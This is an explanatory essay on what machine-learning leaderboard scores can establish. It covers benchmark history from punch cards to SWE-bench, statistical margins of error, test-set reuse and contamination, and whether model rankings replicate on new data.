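# The limits of empirical benchmarking: what leaderboard scores can and cannot show about a method

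## What is a scoring referee, and why did the field adopt it?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, a researcher who wants a program to read handwritten digits collects thousands of pictures of digits, each labeled with the right answer, and runs a procedure that adjusts the program until most of its answers match the labels. To find out whether one program is better than another, researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are shared tasks with shared data and a fixed way of scoring. The results go on a leaderboard, a public ranking of methods or models by their scores. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), the case for a new algorithm now depends largely on whether it beats the best earlier score.

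### One submission, start to finish

The statistician David Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) describes the usual arrangement and calls it the common task framework, a term he took from the linguist Mark Liberman. An organiser publishes training data in which every example has its correct label. Enrolled competitors all try to infer from those data a rule that predicts the labels of new examples. A scoring referee, which may be a person or a program, then runs each submitted rule on test data that the competitors cannot see and reports how often the rule was right. The score does not depend on how the rule works or how it was found, so a rule derived from a theory over five years goes through the same test as one found by tinkering over a weekend.

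A contest could use MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits whose history Hardt and Recht tell in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The common version of MNIST has a training set of 60,000 pictures and a test set of 10,000, each picture a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. A team downloads the training set and may learn from it in any way it likes. It picks a method, meaning a general procedure such as a training algorithm. The nearest-neighbours method, for instance, labels a new picture by looking up the training pictures that resemble it most. Applied to the training set, the method produces a model, one particular trained system that takes in a picture and returns a digit. The team sends the model to the referee, who runs it on the test set, which is used only for scoring, and counts the mistakes. Five hundred mistakes make an error rate of 5.0%. The referee posts that rate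 on the leaderboard, and the team can change something and submit again.

In symbols, for a model $f$ and $n$ test examples, each a picture $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, the referee computes

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this average the empirical error. What people usually want to know is the expected error,

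$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

the average error the model would make on endless new examples $(X, Y)$ from one distribution. A distribution is the source from which examples come, described by how probable each kind of example is.

MNIST's history shows why the distribution matters. The digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had collected its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high-school students. MNIST's creators shuffled the two groups together before splitting them again, so that both sets came from the same mix of writers. A bank that used the winning model on cheques written only by teenagers would face a distribution shift, meaning that the data the model meets in use comes from a different distribution than the test set.

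The real MNIST leaderboard was an informal list on the website of Yann LeCun, one of the creators. In February 1999 it ran from 12.0% error for a simple linear classifier, through 5.0% for nearest neighbours, down to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks. (A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections.)

The Netflix Prize had a stricter referee, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe in their textbook chapter *Datasets*. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix offered a million dollars for the best predictions of its subscribers' ratings. It published about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films and kept about three million more secret. It used half of the secret ratings to score a running leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner. Reserving the second half was a sensible precaution, because 5,169 teams sent in 44,014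 submissions, and each returned score revealed a little about the hidden ratings used to compute it. Donoho writes that a competition's winning rule is essentially ready for immediate use because it has passed its test, but he adds in a footnote that Netflix never implemented this one.

### From punch cards to language models

In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were working on machines that could read handwriting, but only the inventors of each technique had tested it. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, set out to compare the techniques on the same data. They had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their technique got 78.4% of characters right. When Highleyman and Kamentsky rebuilt it and tested it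 on the new characters, it got 19.6% right.

Bledsoe asked for the cards and ran a test, training on 40 of the writers and testing on the other 10, possibly the first time anyone had split a dataset this way. According to Hardt and Recht, his tuned version still misread about 60% of the test characters, and he blamed the small amount of data. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, then got the error down to 41.7% on the same split. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%, and found that human readers misread 15.7%. Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay the postage, though he called the data incomplete and a "temporary standard" and thought a proper standard would need more care. He may have sent out fewer than twenty copies, and by the 1980s hardly anyone remembered the data.

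The idea came back because of money. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a speech-recognition pioneer, starts the story with John Pierce, a senior Bell Labs executive who chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 Pierce published a letter accusing speech-recognition researchers of living off glamour and deceit. He criticized their methods as much as their honesty. In his view, a typical researcher built an elaborate system, it failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite. The work had been "an experience, not an experiment". In the years after 1972, Jelinek's group at IBM solved this problem by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data, with a score that a computer calculated.

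When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme in 1986 at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, he required every participating group to work this way. The groups shared their data and one automatic metric, and NIST curated the datasets. One of the first, TIMIT, came out on CD-ROM in 1988. It grew to 6,300 recorded sentences from 630 speakers, already divided into a training set and a test set. According to Liberman, DARPA's motive at first was mainly to convince sceptics that it was not paying for glamour again.

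Accounts of the effect differ. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the first DARPA speech benchmark to 1987 and reports that leading AI systems failed to beat plain statistical approaches on it, a failure that helped bring on a long slump in AI funding. Liberman credits the same tests with keeping speech and language research funded for decades. Both accounts can be right if the tests reduced funding for the AI systems that did poorly and sustained it for statistical approaches, which Jelinek's group had been building all along.

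In the ImageNet challenge, a computer vision contest held every year from 2010 to 2017, entrants' programs had to label images using 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds. In 2012 a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won by a wide margin, which did much to turn the field towards deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Today's most watched leaderboards rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many combine several tasks and metrics, covering anything from specialist knowledge to what their makers call general intelligence. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and a Quanta Magazine article about him says that new ones are regularly created and solved.

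### Why the practice spread

Many of Wayne's grantees complained at first that the constant testing felt like a return to kindergarten. But Liberman lists advantages that soon became clear. Newcomers got a well-defined task and the data to work on it. Groups that had failed to understand each other now had a common goal. Small gains added up to a curve that a programme manager could show to budget holders, even when there was no product to sell yet. Hardt and Recht also quote a recollection that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour.

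Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, offers a broader explanation, which he calls frictionless reproducibility. Researchers share their data, share code that others can run unmodified, and compete on challenges with a fixed metric and a public leaderboard. When all three are easy to access, a scientist can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing, and post the result for others to change in turn. Donoho supports this explanation by considering what happens when each part is missing. Without the challenge, people explore the data but have no defined task on which to improve. Without shared code, as in the Netflix Prize, they can see who won but cannot build on the winning method. Without common data, as in much clinical research, they cannot check each other's numbers.

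This convincingly explains how ideas travel so fast in machine learning, but Donoho claims more. He thinks AI could not have progressed nearly as quickly in recent years without these habits, and that with them other techniques might have filled deep learning's role. That is harder to establish because the same years brought a vast growth in computing power, perhaps ten-thousandfold worldwide by his own estimate, and billions of dollars of investment, so the fields that had all three habits often had the money as well. His own example of protein structure prediction offers evidence both for and against this claim. Its contest, CASP, has run since 1994 on shared data, shared code and open competition, and for most of that time progress was gradual. The big jump came when the company DeepMind entered with new machine-learning ideas and what Donoho describes as overwhelming computing resources.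 The contest usefully made the jump visible and beyond dispute, but it seems unlikely that the contest alone produced it.

### Three questions about a method

Donoho also admits that, like many mathematically trained scientists, he at first found it hard to accept that a whole research community could rest on leaderboards, with so much of its work lacking theorems. This reaction mixes three questions that are better kept separate: whether a method scores better, whether anything has been proved about it, and why it works. LeNet-5, one of LeCun's neural networks on the 1999 list, can serve as an example.

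There is little doubt that LeNet-5 scored better than the linear classifier, since it misread 0.95% of the test digits and the linear classifier misread 12.0%. Establishing which method scores better takes empirical rigour, which is care in measuring and comparing: unseen test data, equal tuning for every competitor, enough examples, and a stated uncertainty. The old list falls short in places because it gives percentages with no margin of error. This hardly matters for a gap of eleven points, but it does matter for the gap between 0.8% and 0.7%, which is ten pictures.

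A claim is mathematically rigorous when a proof supports it, and a proof covers every case that meets its stated assumptions. For example, one theorem shows that sufficiently large neural networks can approximate a broad class of functions. If the correct function for reading digits belongs to that class, some network comes close to it. The theorem does not establish whether LeNet-5 is large enough or whether training would find the right connection strengths.

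An explanation is an account of which features of a method cause its performance and what would happen if someone changed them. The usual tool is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method and holds the rest fixed. The 1999 list includes a few. When LeCun's group added distorted copies of the training pictures, LeNet-5's error fell from 0.95% to 0.8%, a difference of fifteen pictures that may be partly due to luck. When they replaced the last layer of a smaller network, LeNet-4, with a nearest-neighbours lookup, its error stayed at 1.1%, which suggests that the earlier layers account for most of the network's performance. Comparing scores before and after a deliberate change provided this clue to an explanation, which LeNet-4's rank on the list would not have provided.

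Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind divides rigour differently in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Conceptual rigour is clarity about basic terms such as "intelligence". Epistemic rigour covers whatever establishes scientific knowledge, including both mathematical proof and controlled experiments, as well as the search for explanations. Critics have called deep learning "alchemy" because such explanations are scarce. Operational rigour means building and deploying systems that perform reliably, and Nguyen places benchmarks in this category. He argues that in older branches of engineering, reliable performance follows from theory that people already understand, whereas in AI, testing has to substitute for that understanding.

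Nguyen's division suits his purpose of showing how a technology could advance so far ahead of its science. It is less suited to judging what a leaderboard can establish, because it groups proofs with experiments and separates experiments from benchmarks. A proof holds for every case within its assumptions, whereas an experiment covers only the cases someone tried. A benchmark is much like a controlled experiment because it fixes the data and the metric and varies the method, and both go wrong in similar ways when the tuning is unequal or the examples are few. Empirical rigour therefore covers both Nguyen's benchmarks and the experimental half of his epistemic rigour. His conceptual rigour matches none of the three questions but bears on all of them, because people who disagree about what "understanding" means will also disagree about what a high score on a test of understanding has measured.

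## What does a test score establish?

A referee can rank methods only on the examples it scores. When LeNet-5 beat the linear classifier on MNIST, all that the referee observed was two counts of misread pictures. People who read a leaderboard usually want to conclude more than this, for instance that LeNet-5 will also do better on next year's cheques, or that neural networks are the right tool for handwriting. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmarks to intelligence tests. A psychologist who measures how well someone completes number sequences needs further assumptions before concluding anything about that person's general ability, and the same holds for a benchmark score. They write this as a scheme:

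$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $F$ is a set of models, $M(F)$ is their measured scores, $A$ is the added assumptions and $I$ is the inference. If two people accept the same scores but disagree about what follows, they must disagree about an assumption in $A$, and rerunning the test will not settle that. Larger inferences need more assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka propose a four-step procedure for stating and checking them.

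### From one test set to new examples

The most modest inference goes from a model's empirical error on the test set to its expected error on new examples from the same distribution. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, three conditions together are enough to support it:

- The test data are independent of the model. Training on test examples breaks this condition, and choosing a model because of its test score can break it too.
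- The test examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- There are enough test examples for the empirical error to come close to the expected error.

Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. For example, some dependence between the model and the test data is tolerable, but it increases the margin of error, so the test set has to be larger. The conditions also don't restrict where the training data comes from. If a team trained a model on digits written by Census Bureau employees and tested it on a random sample of high-school students' digits, the score would still be a good estimate of the model's error on students' digits.

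### How many examples are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality answers this for any error rate and any distribution. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state it for $k$ models that someone fixed before looking at the test data. The probability that at least one of the $k$ scores on $n$ examples lies more than $\varepsilon$ away from that model's expected error is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

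The factor $k$ is there because each extra model is another chance to meet an unrepresentative sample, and the bound simply adds those chances up. For 95% confidence, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and one model, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points either way. With 1,000 models, the margin that covers all of them at once is $\sqrt{\ln 40{,}000 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.023$, or about 2.3 points. The margin less than doubles with a thousand times as many models because it depends on $k$ only through a logarithm.

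| Test examples | Margin for one model | Margin for all of 1,000 models fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±6.1 points | ±10.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±2.3 points |
| 40,000 | ±0.7 points | ±1.2 points |

The bound is cautious because it has to cover the worst case. For a model that errs about 1% of the time, the standard error on 10,000 examples is only 0.1 points, so the scores on the old MNIST list were more precise than ±1.4 suggests. In both cases the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

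Comparing two models on the same test set is easier than measuring either one, because the items that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. Blum and Hardt therefore recommend a paired test, which divides the average difference between two models by the standard error of that difference. Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the items in a 4,000-item test, which makes 400 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and the difference between their numbers of wins would typically be around $\sqrt{400} = 20$. A gap of one percentage point is 40 items, or 220 wins to 180, which is two standard errors and about the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously.

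A gap of half a point on the same test is only 20 items, or one standard error. For that gap to equal two standard errors, the test needs 16,000 items, so halving the gap quadruples the required test size. At that size, there are 1,600 disagreements, the standard error is 40 items, and half a point is 80 items.

The ten-picture gap between 0.8% and 0.7% on the MNIST list also can't be interpreted from the percentages alone, because it matters which pictures each model misread. If the better model misread 70 pictures and the other misread the same 70 and ten more, the evidence that it is better is fairly strong. If they misread entirely different pictures, they disagree on 150, the standard error of the gap is about 12 pictures, and the gap could easily be luck.

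The top scores on a leaderboard are often close. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, where 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. They compared the top submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine, using 8,400 separate examples. After correcting for the nine comparisons, they found that only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

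### What reusing a test set does

These margins apply only to models that were fixed before testing. On a leaderboard, people see a score, change their model and submit again. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that once a team modifies a model in response to a test score, the model depends on the test data and the usual guarantee no longer applies. The public score can then keep improving while the model's real performance does not, which is called adaptive overfitting.

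Blum and Hardt give an extreme example that requires no machine learning. Suppose a contest asks for yes-or-no labels and scores each submission on 4,000 hidden ones. A competitor who has never looked at the data submits 400 random lists of answers. By luck, about half of them score slightly better than 50%. The competitor keeps those lists and, for every example, submits the answer that most of them give. The majority vote adds up their small advantages, so the combined list shows an error of about 43% on the scored examples, although it will still be wrong half the time on new ones. That gap of about 7 points is twice the 3.5-point margin that Hoeffding's bound would have given for 401 models fixed in advance.

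*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) recounts how Lubos Motl's team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score in Kaggle's Higgs boson contest, which attracted close to 2,000 participants. The team led the public leaderboard but came eighth in the final ranking. Even without such tuning, public rankings favour lucky submissions, because Kaggle lists each participant by their best public score, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes.

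Kaggle's main defence is the one Netflix used, a private part of the test set that decides the winner. This protects the final result but not the public leaderboard while the contest is running. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm to protect the leaderboard. The referee keeps a record of the lowest error so far and privately computes the error of each new submission. If the new error is lower by more than a fixed step, say half a point, the referee posts it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the referee posts the old error again, so the team learns only that it did not improve by a full step. The competitor with the random lists would get this reply almost every time.

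The guarantee holds because an error rate cannot fall below zero, so with half-point steps there can be only about 200 posted improvements, however many submissions a team makes. This limits the number of possible sequences of posted scores, and therefore the number of different models a team's strategy could lead it to submit. In principle, one could list all these models before the referee scores any of them, so Hoeffding's bound covers every model on the list.

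With a well-chosen step, the Ladder's posted best score stays within roughly $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true best, up to a constant factor. With ordinary posting, the worst-case error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, which quickly becomes useless as submissions accumulate. However, because of the cube root, halving the Ladder's guaranteed error takes about eight times the data, and teams get no accurate score for a submission that fails to improve. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small, which is where the guarantee is weakest. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from the photo contest through a version that posts a score only if it beats the best by at least one standard error, and hardly any places in the top ten changed.

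So little changed partly because the photo contest had shown little overfitting, and this is typical. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits the test set at random and hides private scores until the end, so widespread overfitting would make public scores consistently better than private ones. In the contests with the most submissions (up to 35,000), private accuracy rose in step with public accuracy. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the two differed by only about one percentage point.

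Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues found a problem with the test data in each. Three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and one had a split that was not properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

This is good evidence that ordinary reuse of a test set does much less damage than the worst case allows, and replications of ImageNet with new pictures also support this. Still, the study's most sensitive statistical test found more large gaps than chance alone would usually produce, especially among the top submissions. A one-point effect is small when judging whether a model works, but it matters more for deciding which model ranks first, since adjacent scores at the top often differ by less than a point.

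Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is mild because people who use the test score only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are, in effect, running the Ladder on themselves. Incentives probably help too on Kaggle, where the private ranking decides the prize and an inflated public score wins nothing. A company launching a language model, however, can benefit from an inflated public score, because that is the score its customers see. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which gives advice on designing language-model benchmarks, warns that selecting methods by their scores on one benchmark for years can lead to overfitting, and recommends withholding some test items.

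### When the answers are in the training data

Each score on a test reveals a little about its answers. A language model can learn far more by seeing the answers during training, because developers train it on enormous amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are available with their answers. The presence of test examples in the training data is called contamination.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated the training data of dozens of small language models. They trained the models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with anywhere from 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set of MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. Up to about ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies the score jumped to its near-perfect maximum. When the researchers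 reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero, the level of a model that had never seen the test, so the whole gain came from recall. These models were far too small to do competition mathematics, so the experiment shows that a model can get a near-perfect score without that ability. It cannot show how leaked answers mix with real ability in a large model.

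*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for contamination in four base models that companies have released. Base models are language models that have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The test gives a model some solved examples and a question, and lets it keep writing after it has answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set word for word, with the answers, though none of these were in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions and, in one case, a typo.

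To estimate how much leakage had raised the scores, the study marked every leaked item wrong and recomputed the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE could perhaps have solved many of the leaked items unaided, and its recomputed HumanEval score of 3.66% surely underrates it. ERNIE may also have learned from other leaked items that it did not recite, which the study would have missed. The scores therefore give no support for ranking ERNIE first and little for ranking it last.

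### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. OpenAI then had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

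OpenAI gave two reasons. The first was that many of the hidden tests were faulty. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. Others checked for fixes that the description didn't mention. The audit therefore found about 82 faulty tasks among the benchmark's 500. If no solution written from the task description alone could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

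The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original human repair or the exact wording of the task, and Gemini 3 Flash once did so when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify, yet the model mentioned that parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which release had introduced it.

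Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record rose over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory may not explain all 31. OpenAI's examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much of any score came from that. OpenAI concluded that improvements increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

The clearest failure among the three conditions is that the test data were no longer independent of the models. The other two conditions were doubtful from the start. Tasks from the same project share habits and conventions, so 500 tasks from 12 projects provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. Even if the tasks were unrelated, the usual margin of error for a model scoring 80% would be about 3.5 percentage points either way.

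The faulty tests are a different kind of problem. The three conditions connect a score to the expected error, but the tests determine what counts as an error. Because these tests rejected working code, the score measured the wrong thing, and a larger or perfectly secret test set would only have measured it more precisely.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% were broken, the sound tasks could contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete repairs passed. To pass the rest, a model had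 to guess or remember requirements that the task did not state.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published neither set of task-by-task verdicts, so outsiders cannot recompute the scores on the sound tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail that reports how people reviewed the tasks, any unstated test requirements, any checks for leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset. This seems a modest request, since OpenAI must have had the verdicts to calculate its percentages.

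### Fair contests and large claims

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) think that no published, fixed benchmark can avoid leakage. They advise treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over a network. Rigorous evaluation therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks, which competitions provide. Thousands of teams attempt the same task at the same time, when none of them has seen it before.

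The best contests score models on answers that did not exist when the teams built them. In a contest called CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later. To address the weakness of SWE-bench, the organisers of the Konwinski Prize froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on problem reports that programmers had filed in the meantime.

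All the authors worked at Kaggle, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they are frank about how often contests go wrong. In a contest to detect alien radio signals, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so the timestamps revealed the labels. The artificial signals also differed from the real background in numerical precision, which was enough to tell them apart. The authors argue that thousands of competitors find such leaks quickly. They accept that a task is no longer new after the contest, so nobody can repeat the evaluation under the same conditions, but they choose robustness over reproducibility where the two conflict.

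Their case for keeping test data independent of the models is strong, but their account of what the new tasks represent is weaker. They argue that generative AI has irreparably broken the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution, because the goal is now good performance on tasks unlike anything in training. But a score can estimate expected error even when the test doesn't resemble the training data, as long as the test examples are a fair sample of some population of tasks. For deliberately novel tasks, it is hard to say what that population is. For one series of contests, an international team of mathematicians wrote new olympiad problems. A score on those problems estimates how a model would do on more problems from the same team, and extending it to mathematics in general takes further assumptions.

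In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) examines the claims people make from benchmark scores. At major AI conferences, the share of papers that claim state-of-the-art performance in their abstracts often exceeds 30%. Such a claim usually means that the model has the best average score over several tasks. Oh argues that readers also tend to assume that the improvement is meaningfully large, that the model wins on most of the tasks, and that it would still lead if a few tasks were left out.

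Oh checked these assumptions on ten public leaderboards covering language, vision, speech, video, tables and time series. For almost every leaderboard this meant comparing each pair among the top 20 models, about 1,700 pairs in all. The higher-ranked model passed if

- its average lead was more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks,
- it won on more than 60% of the tasks, and
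- reversing the ranking would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

In more than half of the pairs, the higher-ranked model failed at least one of these tests. This failure rate ranged from 39% on a version of MMLU, a 57-subject exam for language models, to 75% on a time-series benchmark. On MMLU, it was highest among the top ten models, where state-of-the-art claims concentrate. The first-place model led the second by 0.08%.

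Part of the headline figure comes from counting a pair as fragile if it fails any one of three tests. On MMLU, between 23% and 35% of pairs failed each individual test. A low win rate can reflect differences between tasks rather than weak evidence. A model that is much better at chemistry and slightly worse at everything else may really have the best average, and someone who cares about the average should choose it. Oh accepts this and objects only to calling such a model superior in general. Adding more tasks would not obviously help, since the rate on MMLU was about the same with 7 subjects as with 57.

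Even these tests treat the trained models as fixed. Oh cites earlier research that found that differences due to the choice of data and settings are often as large as the improvements papers report, so a model from a second training run of the same method might have ranked differently.

The two papers are compatible, because Sculley and colleagues want better measurements and Oh wants narrower conclusions drawn from them. Oh recommends writing that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" and reporting how many tasks it won, which requires no new experiments. The winner of a well-run contest can claim first place with more confidence than the leader of a public benchmark, because no competitor saw a private score before the deadline. But a contest with a single dataset provides no evidence that the winner performs consistently across tasks.

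## Does a lead on one test carry over to others?

A leaderboard gives each model a score and a rank, and either can carry over to another test without the other. Suppose three models get 90%, 85% and 80% on one set of pictures, and 70%, 66% and 61% on a harder set. Every score drops by about 20 points, but the order stays the same. A hospital that wants to use the best of the three needs to know its score, because the hospital has to plan for the model's mistakes. A researcher deciding which of the three to build on mostly needs only the order.

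Researchers can test whether a lead carries over by scoring existing models on new data, or by using the same methods to train new models on new data. Papers usually recommend a method rather than a particular trained model, so retraining is the more relevant check, but it takes far more computation.

### ImageNet, rebuilt and replaced

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a second test set for ImageNet by repeating the steps that produced the first. They collected photos uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period, hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and sampled 10,000 images. They also made a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on both new test sets.

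Every model did worse on the new tests, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. By one measure, the drop on ImageNet equalled about five years of progress. Yet the models' order hardly changed. AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, came 64th on both ImageNet tests, and a later network, ResNet-152, came 21st on both. The order changed somewhat at the top, where the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first.

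To find the cause of the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. If $\hat{R}$ and $R$ are a model's empirical and expected error on the old test, and $\hat{R}'$ and $R'$ are the same for the new one, then

$$\hat{R}' - \hat{R} = \underbrace{(R - \hat{R})}_{\text{reuse of the old test}} + \underbrace{(R' - R)}_{\text{distribution shift}} + \underbrace{(\hat{R}' - R')}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

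Sampling error on 10,000 pictures is about one point, which is far too small. If reuse were to blame, later models should have lost the most, since their makers had more old scores to learn from. The opposite happened. On ImageNet, the new accuracies lay close to the line

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2,$$

so each point gained on the old test was worth 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it was worth 1.7. That leaves distribution shift, and Recht and colleagues could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures. A slightly different way of cleaning the data had moved the scores by more than ten points.

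Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, also found much lower scores when they recreated ImageNet by choosing web images by their captions alone. They think the original selection process, in which people looked at each picture, favoured stereotypical examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the order of the models again stayed stable.

These replications kept ImageNet's classes, and the models had all learned from ImageNet's training data. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) changed both. Its dataset matches ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures per class, but shares none of ImageNet's classes. A program picked the pictures from a huge web collection by comparing each caption with the definition of the class, and nobody checked the results. The two datasets look so different that a network trained to tell them apart was right 97% of the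 time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on the new data. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. AlexNet scored about 40%, compared with 57% on ImageNet, and the best design scored about 60%, compared with 85%. The best score was about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both datasets.

A researcher who knows the expected ranking can easily keep tuning any model that is out of place until the results match that ranking. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same number of tuning runs over the same few settings, and widened the search only if a model failed to train at all.

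This is strong evidence that the major advances on ImageNet were not specific to ImageNet, but weaker evidence about any single record. Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that had become popular, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have become popular. When they repeated the training on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best designs overlapped. They also cite Kornblith and colleagues, who found that the ranking of designs did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older image datasets.

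### Hardt's explanation of why benchmarks worked

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt uses these results to explain why the field made rapid progress with benchmarks even though researchers put their test sets on the internet. According to statistical theory, the test sets should have been locked away, and benchmarks should have failed because they weren't. Hardt argues that scores don't replicate from one dataset to another but rankings largely do, and that the rankings were what the field took from its benchmarks.

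A small calculation shows how an order can survive bad data. Suppose the task has two possible answers and a fraction $\rho$ of the test labels are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy $a$ then gets a measured accuracy of

$$(1-\rho)\,a + \rho\,(1-a) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,a.$$

With 20% of the labels wrong, a model that is truly 90% accurate scores 74%, and one that is 80% accurate scores 68%. Both scores are far too low and the lead has shrunk from ten points to six, but the better model still scores higher. According to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group proved that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect only one label per example, which frees effort for labeling more examples. The calculation above assumes the errors are random. If the wrong labels tend to match one model's mistakes, that model gains an unfair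 advantage.

Hardt's explanation fits the ImageNet years well, although nobody can check what would have happened in the 2010s with a different benchmark. He does not extend it to today's language models. Their makers train them on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a weaker model can score higher because it was trained on more data relevant to the test. Hardt suggests training all models on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

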